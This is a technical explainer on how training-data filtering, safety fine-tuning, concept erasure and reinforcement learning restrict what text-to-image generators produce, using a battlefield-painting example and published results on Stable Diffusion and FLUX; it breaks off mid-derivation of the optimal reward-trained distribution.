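# How safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning restrict what commercial image generators produce

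## Where a restriction in an image generator can come from

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most people use one through a commercial service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google DeepMind's Gemini or the FLUX models from Black Forest Labs. All of these services limit what they will produce, so a user may get a written refusal, an error message, or a picture that leaves out part of what they asked for. Developers impose these limits largely to prevent serious abuse, above all non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual pictures of real people made without their consent) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many also restrict gore, hateful imagery and depictions of self-harm.

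An image service may fail to return a requested picture for three reasons, which can look identical to the user. The developer may have kept that kind of picture out of the training data, so the generator never learned to draw it. The generator may have learned to draw it, and the developer then trained the generator further to stop. Or the generator can still draw it, but other software in the service intercepts the request or the result.

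Suppose a user makes a harmless request for an oil painting of a battlefield after the fighting, with visible wounds, and the service returns a bloodless scene or no picture at all. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the safeguards around ChatGPT's image generator, describes a policy that generally allows violence in artistic and fictional contexts but restricts photorealistic, graphic violence in certain contexts. The painting should usually get through under that policy, so if it doesn't, some part of the system is probably more restrictive than the policy.

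### How the picture gets made

Many generators are diffusion models. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes how generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise that the network estimates, until a clean image remains.

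Flow matching is a close relative, popular because it is simple to state and to program. Call the random noise $x_0$ and a real training picture $x_1$. In training, the program blends the two in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. To make a new picture, the program draws fresh noise and takes many small steps:

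$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \; v_\theta(t, x_t, y)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt in numerical form, $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At every step, this direction points towards an average of the clean images that fit both the half-formed picture and the prompt, according to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026).

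The prompt usually gets an extra push. The program computes one direction with the prompt and one without it (written $\emptyset$), then exaggerates the difference. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$v = v_\theta(t, x, \emptyset) + w\,\big[v_\theta(t, x, y) - v_\theta(t, x, \emptyset)\big]$$

With $w = 1$, this is the prediction under the prompt. A larger $w$ gives more weight to what the prompt contributes. If the prompt mentions wounds and the network has learned what wounds look like, the term in brackets shifts the prediction towards them.

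Any restriction that changes the picture's content while the generator is making it has to act on the formula's weights $\theta$, its prompt $y$, or its rule for combining the predictions. All other restrictions act before the first step or after the last one.

Some newer generators, such as the one OpenAI put into GPT-4o in 2025, work differently. OpenAI describes it as an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT, which means it produces its output in sequence, each piece depending on the pieces before it, as a language model does when it writes a sentence. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's earlier generator, DALL·E 3, removed noise from pixels, while the new one is part of the same model that writes the text. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained the model jointly on online images and text. Although this model has no noise to remove, a restriction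 can still enter in the same places: the weights, the prompt and the sampling rule.

### The battlefield painting, stage by stage

Papers on open models tend to list only a few safeguards. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists four: filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model, guiding it during generation, and filtering the output. A commercial service can intervene at more points because a chat model usually sits between the user and the generator.

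The earliest source of restriction is data filtering, which happens before training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports an effort to remove the most explicit material from the training set, including graphic violence. OpenAI also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery compared with DALL·E 2, and relied more on narrow filters for categories such as hateful imagery. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, and loosening them made the dataset larger and less skewed. For the battlefield painting, the breadth of the filter matters a great deal. A narrow filter might remove photographs of real injuries but leave centuries of war painting, while a broad one could remove the paintings too. The generator would then have been trained on images of smoke, horses and uniforms, but on few images of open wounds.

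Even a thorough filter on the training data doesn't guarantee that a generator won't produce bloody images, because generators can recombine what they have learned. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spider-Man from the data, and whose model might still produce something that resembles him. Similarly, a generator that has learned torn cloth, pale skin and red paint may be able to produce something close to a wound.

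Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can also restrict content through how it uses the data. If pictures of wounded soldiers are captioned only "battle scene", the network is unlikely to learn from them to connect the word "wound" with the sight of one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among its safety measures, separately from dataset filtering, but doesn't explain the term. In work on language models, it usually means labelling training examples by how acceptable they are, so that the developer can later use the labels to request acceptable output. If Google DeepMind means the same thing, its generator could have learned to associate wounds with a label that the service never uses.

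The next possible source is post-training of the generator, which covers all training after pretraining. In safety fine-tuning, developers train the model on a small, chosen set of examples or targets so that it stops producing certain content. Concept erasure makes the same kind of change for one named concept. Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates pictures, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning to suppress "certain concepts" connected with NCII and CSAM. Google DeepMind lists supervised fine-tuning and RL from human and critic feedback.

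All of these methods change $\theta$. After such training, the same prompt and starting noise produce a different image, perhaps of a soldier lying on the grass with no blood on his coat. The software shows no error message because it has run normally. This can happen even if the developer never meant to restrict wounds. Training against photographic gore might also affect oil paintings, and a reward for pictures that people like could remove blood simply because raters score bloody pictures lower. *When Safety Collides* (2026) warns that, as a side effect, edits to a model's weights may degrade image quality in safe as well as unsafe domains.

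A restriction can also come from post-training of the chat model, which reads the request before the image generator runs. OpenAI says the chat model can refuse to start the generator on the basis of "its post-training safety measures". The user then gets a polite written refusal instead of an image. Because the generator never ran, the refusal doesn't show what it can draw.

A chat model can also reword a request before passing it to the image generator. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite prompts, partly to add detail and partly to enforce rules, for instance by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning. The more recent "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also uses web search and reasoning to turn a basic prompt into a detailed image. If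 the rewritten request reads "weary soldiers on a misty field at dusk", the generator draws that, and the result is as bloodless as if someone had retrained the weights. The rewriting behavior doesn't have to come from training. For the demographic part of the rewriting, OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with only a tuned set of written instructions to ChatGPT.

Steering during sampling changes the combining rule and leaves the weights and the prompt as they are. DALL·E 3 is again a commercial example, though its steering targeted mildly sexual content, not violence. When a classifier flagged a finished image, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag, which steered sampling away from images that would trigger the classifier. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) is more selective. It estimates how harmful the prompt is and applies the correction only to the unsafe regions of the image. In the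 battlefield example, this might keep the composition, the sky and the horses but remove the soldiers' wounds.

A restriction can come from filters, which are separate classifiers or monitoring models that the service runs before and after the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks a request against policy before it goes to the generator, a second monitor that examines the text and any uploaded images, and a final check of the finished picture before the user sees it. If a prompt check blocks a request because of the word "wounds", the generator draws nothing, whereas the final check discards a picture in which the generator has already drawn the wounds, possibly well.

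Which stage blocks the painting can depend on how someone uses the model. Black Forest Labs says its data filtering for FLUX.2 targeted nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and its fine-tuning targeted nonconsensual intimate imagery and CSAM. It lists violence and gore only among the filters on its hosted services. By that account, someone who runs the downloadable weights without filters might get images of wounds that the hosted service would block.

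### Missing, suppressed and blocked content

Content is missing when the generator never learned to produce it. It is suppressed when the generator learned to produce it but later training discouraged it. It is blocked when the surrounding service stops it, whether or not the generator could have produced it. Prompt rewriting and sampling-time steering also count as blocking, even though the user still gets a picture, because they leave the generator's weights unchanged.

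The distinction adapts one that Bogen and colleagues draw between removing the influence of data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. They count output filters as suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, defines suppression similarly broadly, as acting on the input, the network's internal state or the output. For image generators, it helps to divide suppression into filters and changes to the weights, because a developer can switch off a filter quickly, whereas every copy of the model contains the changed weights.

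The categories are not sharply separated. A generator trained on only a handful of images of wounds may draw them badly, so that content is partly missing. Several restrictions can also apply at once, and a commercial developer will normally want them to, so that one layer catches what another lets through. A developer who tries to remove content from a model may only suppress it. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a particular piece of information in a model's weights, as they could a row in a database. Their "gold standard" for removal is to train a new model from scratch without the data, which is often prohibitively expensive.

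### The counterfactual question

Saying that post-training restricts a generator means comparing what it draws with what a version with the same pretraining data but no safety training would draw, and that version may not exist.

One painting can't answer that, because each run starts from different random noise. The answer has to be a difference between two rates. For pretraining data $D$, with the same prompts and with the service's filters, rewriting and steering switched off for both models:

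$$\text{effect} = P(\text{wounds} \mid D, \text{no safety training}) - P(\text{wounds} \mid D, \text{safety training})$$

If 60 of 100 paintings show wounds without the safety training and 5 of 100 do with it, the training accounts for a drop of 55 percentage points. If only 3 of 100 showed wounds without the training, it would have almost nothing to suppress, and wounds would be rare because of the data, the captions or the model's lack of skill. Measuring the effect of data filtering requires changing $D$ while keeping the later training the same. An experiment that changes both together can't separate their effects.

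If filtering or safety training alone would have been enough to keep wounds out of the images, taking away the safety training changes nothing. The formula then gives an effect of zero, even though the same training would have removed the wounds from a generator that had learned them. The size of the effect therefore depends on both the data and the training, so a result from an open model with gory training data doesn't necessarily hold for a commercial one with a filtered dataset.

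Developers are well placed to run the comparison because they can keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Black Forest Labs gave early, intermediate and final checkpoints to Cinder, an outside testing firm. An early checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a model that lacks only the safety training. Post-training also teaches a generator to follow prompts and make attractive pictures, and a checkpoint saved before any post-training lacks that training too. A better control would be a model given the same post-training with only the safety material removed.

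Post-training can affect both what a system draws and whether it agrees to draw. On the same day in March 2025, OpenAI credited "aggressive post-training" for its new model's visual fluency and, in the safety document, attributed the chat model's refusals to post-training as well. The two effects were easy to separate in DALL·E 3, because ChatGPT and the generator were separate models. When one model does both jobs, training it to decline requests in words could in principle also change what it draws when it accepts them. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called greater control over image behaviour the most impactful change in the move away from DALL·E, since a developer can now align the pictures with the rest of the model's behaviour training. For the battlefield painting, that leaves two counterfactuals to test, one without the safety training that shaped the drawing and one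 without the safety training that shaped the conversation. It may be hard to remove either alone, because both changed the same weights.

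## Experiments with safety fine-tuning on open models

Researchers need a generator's weights to compare it with and without safety training, and most commercial developers keep theirs private. Academic work therefore relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers fine-tune a copy of a model until it stops producing a certain kind of content, usually nudity, then run the original and the copy on the same prompts. They usually use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model from 2022. It has a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a denoising network (a U-Net), and a decoder that turns the network's output into pixels.

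### Pairing an unsafe prompt with a safe picture

Supervised safety fine-tuning uses the same noise-prediction task as pretraining. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error between the added noise $\epsilon$ and the network's prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y, t) \big\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ is the amount of noise, $y$ is the caption, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures and draws of noise.

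Pretraining uses captions that are supposed to describe their pictures, but in safety fine-tuning the developer deliberately mismatches them. In the battlefield painting example, the caption asks for visible wounds, but the picture paired with it shows the same field and soldiers with no blood. The program adds noise to the bloodless picture, gives the network the caption about wounds, and trains it to predict the noise that must be removed to recover the bloodless scene. The formula doesn't penalise blood, but the word "wounds" acquires a new visual meaning because every picture that training now pairs with it is bloodless.

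*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses this loss with unusually careful pairs, in which the safe picture keeps everything harmless that the prompt asked for. The base model stays frozen, and a separate module learns a correction to its noise prediction. The module is also trained on ordinary captioned photographs so that it adds no correction when the prompt is harmless. Someone with the weights could presumably leave the module out, whereas training that changes the generator itself is harder to undo.

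The method depends heavily on the quality of its safe pictures, as *PromptSafe* (2025) points out. If they are dull or badly drawn, the model learns to answer unsafe prompts with similar pictures. Developers usually mix in harmless pairs so that the model doesn't lose its other skills. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) prefer reinforcement learning because the examples in this method are fixed before training starts, so they can't respond to whatever unsafe pictures the model still makes halfway through.

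### Erasing a concept by name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method that needs no training pictures, only the name of the concept. They begin with what the edited model should do, which is to make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_{\text{edited}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x)}{P_{\text{original}}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

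The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Up to sign and scale, a diffusion model's noise prediction is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule therefore turns the formula into a target for the noise prediction:

$$\text{target} = \epsilon(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, one with the concept as the prompt and one with no prompt.

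A noise prediction is a long list of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and $\eta$ is 1. The target is $0.2 - (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$. The prompt originally raised this number by 0.6, and the tuned model learns to lower it by 0.6. With $\eta = 0$, the target would be 0.2, and the model would learn to ignore the prompt. With $\eta = 3$, the target would be $-1.6$.

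This is the guidance formula that generators already use during sampling, but with a negative weight, and training stores the result in $\theta$. Ordinary guidance then amplifies it. At a typical guidance strength of 7.5, the original model would produce $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.7$, while the tuned model would produce $0.2 - 7.5 \times 0.6 = -4.3$ if its prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2.

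In each training step, the copy being trained makes a partly denoised picture from the concept's name. The frozen original then makes its two predictions for that picture, and the program adjusts the copy's weights to bring the copy's prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this step 1,000 times, with one picture each time.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" also found that the effect of erasure depends on which weights are tuned. The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Tuning only those layers (ESD-x) mostly affects prompts that name the concept. Erasing Van Gogh's style this way had little effect on other painters' styles. Tuning the remaining layers instead (ESD-u) also removed aspects of his style from other artists' pictures. The paper uses ESD-u for nudity, because a model can draw nudity when the prompt never mentions it. Similarly,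 ESD-x applied to "wounds" might still leave blood in a picture of "the aftermath of a cavalry charge".

Among later methods, some compute the new weights in a single step, without repeated training, and many map the unwanted concept to a fixed, generic substitute such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the choice of substitute affects both how well the erasure works and how much it degrades harmless content. The best substitutes were closely related to the erased concept but not synonyms for it.

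### Why the comparison isolates post-training

The original model is a public download, and the tuned copy comes from the same pretraining run, so both share the same pretraining pictures and captions. In the formula for the effect of safety training, $D$ is the same on both sides. No chat model rewrites the prompts, and the researchers count what the generator produces before any filter could block it. If the copy produces less nudity under the same sampling settings, the fine-tuning caused the drop.

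Gandikota and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.0, which its developers had trained on data filtered to remove explicit images. Version 2.0 produced fewer nude pictures, but the two versions came from separate training runs, so the difference can't measure the effect of post-training.

Even a clean comparison depends on how the images are scored. Most of these studies use NudeNet, an automatic detector of exposed body parts, but their counts for the same unmodified model differ. On prompts from the same public benchmark, Gandikota and colleagues report 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, while a 2026 study described below counts 613 detections. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore informative only when both figures come from the same study.

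### How far unsafe output falls

The benchmark, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), contains 4,703 prompts, many of which don't explicitly ask for anything unsafe. Erasing nudity at $\eta = 1$ reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, or from about 17% of the prompts to 3%.

General image quality barely changed. Gandikota and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. FID fell from 14.50 to 13.68, a slight improvement because lower scores are better. They suggest the improvement may be because the real pictures, from the COCO dataset, contain no nudity. They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and the score fell from 0.1592 to 0.1585.

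More recent methods push the unsafe rate lower. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning only the text encoder, using 6,911 pairs of sexual prompts and harmless counterparts. Training moves the encoder's output for each unsafe prompt towards a safe target, so that the unchanged U-Net produces a harmless picture. A second term in the loss keeps the encoder's output for harmless prompts close to the original. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 34.3% to 1.2%. Training took only about 108 updates, in two passes through the data with batches of 128.

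In the same study, Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal activity, subjects closer to the battlefield painting. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Q16, a classifier that recognises many kinds of inappropriate picture. On I2P's violence prompts, the share of images flagged as unsafe fell from 41.9% to 2.7%. Post-training can therefore remove most violent imagery from a generator that had learned to draw it. However, a model that stopped following prompts altogether would also do well on this test, so the unsafe rate means little without a measure of what else the model can no longer draw.

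### Damage to permitted pictures

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten easily recognised kinds of object from an image generator, one at a time, and used a classifier to identify 500 generated pictures of each kind. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly, cutting accuracy on French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other nine from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" affected the other objects less but mostly failed. Accuracy on churches was still 54.2%, and in some cases the model removed the crosses but kept the buildings.

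Increasing the erasure strength, $\eta$, removes slightly more of the target concept but lowers accuracy on ordinary objects much more. When the target was nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered accuracy by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 3 removed 88% and lowered accuracy by 14%, and raising it to 10 removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

The harm is also uneven across concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" affects pictures of a red bus, while erasing "car" can fail to erase "red car". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found distortions and unwanted erasure in concepts that look like the target or have a related meaning. A test that checks only unrelated objects would miss most of these effects, so *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark with more than 200 concept categories, also tests visually similar concepts. By analogy, a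 generator trained not to draw wounds might still draw castles well but make mistakes with red cloaks, surgeons or a painting of the Crucifixion.

### Why high utility scores can mislead

Yousaf and colleagues set out to show that standard quality measures miss a different kind of damage, in which the model still makes attractive pictures but follows the prompt less closely. FID does not take the prompt into account, so it does not penalize an attractive picture of the wrong thing. CLIPScore compares the prompt and the picture as wholes, so a picture with two horses and a red flag can still score well when the prompt asks for three horses and a blue flag.

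They used TIFA, a benchmark that breaks each prompt into questions about the picture, such as how many horses there are or what colour the flag is. It has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, which a multimodal language model, Qwen-3-32B, answered. They compared their method, SAGE, with eight earlier ones, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four of the eight appear below alongside SAGE. DES and AdvUnlearn, like SAGE, change the text encoder, while RECE and MACE edit the U-Net.

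| Version | Unsafe on I2P sexual prompts | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 34.3% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |
| DES | 1.2% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| RECE | 6.0% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |

DES is the clearest case of the "illusion" in the paper's title. Its FID was better than the original model's, and its CLIPScore was only one point lower. But its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. Its score on food questions fell the most, from 84.1 to 71.1, even though the training pairs were about sex and weren't meant to restrict food. CLIPScore stayed nearly constant across TIFA's categories, so it didn't show the larger drop for food.

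The claim holds better for FID than for CLIPScore. Yousaf and colleagues tested nine safety methods, and CLIPScore and TIFA ranked them in almost the same order. Readers could therefore have used the small CLIPScore drops in older papers to tell roughly which methods did the most harm, but not how much harm they did or to which subjects.

Their explanation is that safety training squeezes together the text encoder's outputs, called embeddings. They measure the spread of a batch of $B$ harmless prompts as the average squared distance from the batch's mean:

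$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \big\| z_i - \bar z \big\|^2$$

DES reduced the spread of prompt embeddings to 0.80 of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 0.72. Prompts also gained new neighbours, as the encoder placed them near prompts it had previously kept apart. Both changes would make it harder for the U-Net to tell "three" from "two". Within DES, the categories whose embeddings were squeezed most tended to lose the most on TIFA (a correlation of $-0.86$), as did those whose neighbours changed most ($-0.90$).

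Correlations across eleven categories of one method don't establish a cause, but Yousaf and colleagues also tested changes to the training loss. SAGE adds two terms to the DES loss, one that penalises any shrinking of the spread and one that keeps similar prompts similar. Adding only the spread term raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding only the neighbour term raised it to 76.0, almost the original model's score, but average unsafe output across their five test sets rose slightly, from 1.0% to 1.7%. Four of those sets consist of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The full method produces 1.2% unsafe output and scores 75.4 on TIFA, slightly below the neighbour term alone. These results are good evidence that at least part of the damage comes from how these methods train the text encoder, and that a developer could avoid it.

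Results were similar on other benchmarks. On GenEval, which checks objects, colours and counts, the original model scored 60.8, SAGE 59.8, DES 56.7 and MACE 36.2. On 100 long, detailed prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0.

SAGE's side effects aren't small in every case the paper covers. For the version that also suppresses violence, the paper reports only CLIPScore, which falls from the original model's 26.5 to 24.9. That is a bigger drop than DES showed in the sexual-content test, and by the paper's own argument, it could hide much more damage. The method also requires someone to name the unsafe concept in advance and applies only to models whose safety training changes the text encoder.

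### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to commercial generators

Researchers still build on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a four-year-old model with around a billion parameters and only lightly filtered training data. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared testing library in September 2026 with twelve techniques for removing concepts. Eleven of them target Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the twelfth uses a variant of it, with newer versions left to future work. A common base makes the methods comparable, but it also concentrates the field's knowledge on one model.

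The same method can work less well on another model in the same family. When Yousaf and colleagues applied SAGE to Stable Diffusion 2.1, it still suppressed most of the unsafe content, but unsafe output averaged 12.2% across their five test sets, ten times the rate on version 1.4. TIFA, which measures how closely images match their prompts, fell by 3.4 points instead of 0.9.

FLUX.1 [dev] is an open-weight flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters that Black Forest Labs distilled from its commercial model, FLUX.1 [pro]. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that most erasure methods don't transfer directly to FLUX.1 because they rely on the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which it lacks. FLUX.1 also processes prompts with two text encoders, CLIP and T5. Replacing the CLIP encoder with one that had undergone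 erasure cut nudity by nearly 50%. The remaining nudity may be due to T5, which still received the original prompt.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, adapted the older methods to FLUX.1 [dev] and tested them on the I2P prompts. Gandikota and colleagues' ESD-u reduced NudeNet's detections from 605 to 312, a drop of 48%, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different detector settings and Fan and colleagues had to adapt ESD-u to an architecture it wasn't built for. Their own method, designed for flow-matching models, reduced detections to 182, 70% below the original. It trains a small set of added weights and alters any update that would harm unrelated concepts by more than a set tolerance. FID rose only from 21.32 to 21.67, and the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 30.35. UCE reduced detections slightly further, to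 173, but its FID was 30.71.

Those totals include armpits, bellies and feet, which account for 377 of the original model's 605 detections. In the remaining, more explicit categories, Fan and colleagues' method reduced detections from 228 to 58, a drop of 75%. Even by this stricter count, fine-tuning can suppress content in a large, modern generator, although methods tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are a poor guide to how much. The evidence on collateral damage is weaker because it relies on FID and CLIP, which did not reveal DES's trouble with food.

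These experiments don't measure the effect of safety fine-tuning in a commercial generator. A developer can train for far more than a thousand updates and can include safety examples throughout post-training instead of adding them to a finished model. That could make suppression stronger and less damaging than in the academic work. But if the developer had already filtered the training data heavily, fine-tuning could have a much smaller effect than the drop from 34.3% to 1.2%. Even FLUX.1 [dev] isn't an ideal baseline, because the released weights may already reflect some safety training.

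Generators that build an image piece by piece, like the one in GPT-4o, differ even more from the models in these experiments. They have no noise prediction to reverse, so Gandikota and colleagues' training target can't apply to them as written. *Obliviate* (2026) is among the first attempts to erase concepts from such models.

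## Experiments with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) and preference optimisation require only a judgement of finished pictures, whereas supervised fine-tuning and concept erasure require someone to decide in advance what the generator should draw in place of the unwanted content. The judgement can come from a person, a classifier or a few lines of code. Because it can concern safety, beauty or the number of objects in a picture, the same kind of training can restrict a generator on purpose or by accident.

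### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

RL suits problems like chess, where a player makes many moves and learns only at the end whether they worked. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a move and called their method DDPO. Count the steps downwards, so that $x_T$ is pure noise and $x_0$ is the finished picture. At step $t$, the situation consists of the prompt $c$, the step number and the half-finished picture $x_t$. The move is the choice of a slightly cleaner picture, $x_{t-1}$. The network predicts an average for it, $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise, so the move is a random draw from a bell curve whose centre and width the program knows:

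$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Only the finished picture earns a reward, a single number $r(x_0, c)$.

Computing the probability that a diffusion model will produce one particular finished picture is impractical, but the probability of each small step is a simple formula. Black and colleagues could therefore use a standard RL result, the policy gradient, which gives the change in the weights that raises the average reward $J$:

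$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

The gradient of the logarithm points in the direction that makes the step just taken more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes the update larger for pictures that scored well. In the battlefield example, the generator might make a few hundred paintings, and a classifier might give 1 to each painting without visible wounds and 0 to the rest. Training then makes every step that led to a bloodless painting slightly more likely. Because probabilities add up to one, steps that led to wounds become less likely, even though nobody supplied a picture of what to draw instead. The program then repeats the process on a new batch made with the updated weights.

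Black and colleagues first used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with rewards unrelated to safety, which favoured small files, large files, high predicted aesthetic scores, or a close match to the prompt according to LLaVA, a model that describes images. When rewarded for small files, the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. The captions in its pretraining data would not have taught it to do this on request, because people rarely caption pictures with their file size.

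### Comparing pictures made from the same prompt

Most current work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each picture against others made from the same prompt. For a group of pictures with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the program computes an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the generator makes four battlefield paintings. Three are bloodless and score 1, and one shows wounds and scores 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each bloodless painting has an advantage of 0.58 and the one with wounds has an advantage of −1.73. Training then directly reduces the probability of the steps that led to the wounds. If all four paintings had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

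*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to flow-matching models. These models normally add no randomness after the starting noise, so RL has no alternative steps to compare. Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step and corrects the predicted direction to compensate, so that in theory the half-finished pictures have the same distribution as before. It also trains on rough pictures made in 10 steps, although the finished model still uses 40. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, the benchmark of objects, colours and counts, from 63% to 95%. Part of the reward measured how close the number of objects was to the number requested. A picture with three horses when the prompt asked for four would score $1 - |3-4|/4 = 0.75$.

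The usual objective has two brakes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the picture. Clipping this ratio limits how far one batch of pictures can move the model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, limits how far the model can drift from the base model $p_0$ over the whole run. In Flow-GRPO, this term is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the trained and base models predict.

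This method is still in use. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both clipping and a divergence penalty, while the generic training loop in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses clipping without the penalty. *OP-GRPO* (2026) makes training more efficient by learning from pictures made by other versions of the model and correcting for the differences between those versions and the one being trained.

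### The ideal result of reward training

The divergence penalty makes it possible to work out what perfect training would produce. For one prompt, the aim is to choose the distribution of pictures $p$ that maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_0(x \mid c)}\right]$$

The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model hasn't changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of changing it.

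The best distribution turns out to be

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p_0(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_0(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Substituting this into $J(p)$ cancels the $p_0$ terms and leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p^*(x \mid c)}\right]$$

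The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The second is the divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which can't be negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Choosing $p = p^*$ is therefore optimal.

Suppose 20% of the base model's pictures for a prompt are unsafe, and the reward is 1 for safe pictures and 0 for unsafe ones. With $\beta = 1$, the safe pictures have a total weight of $0.8 \times e = 2.17$ and the unsafe ones keep their weight of 0.2, so the unsafe share falls to $0.2 / 2.37$, or about 8.4%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the safe weight is $0.8 \times e^5 = 118.7$, and the unsafe share is about 0.17%. The starting share matters a great deal:

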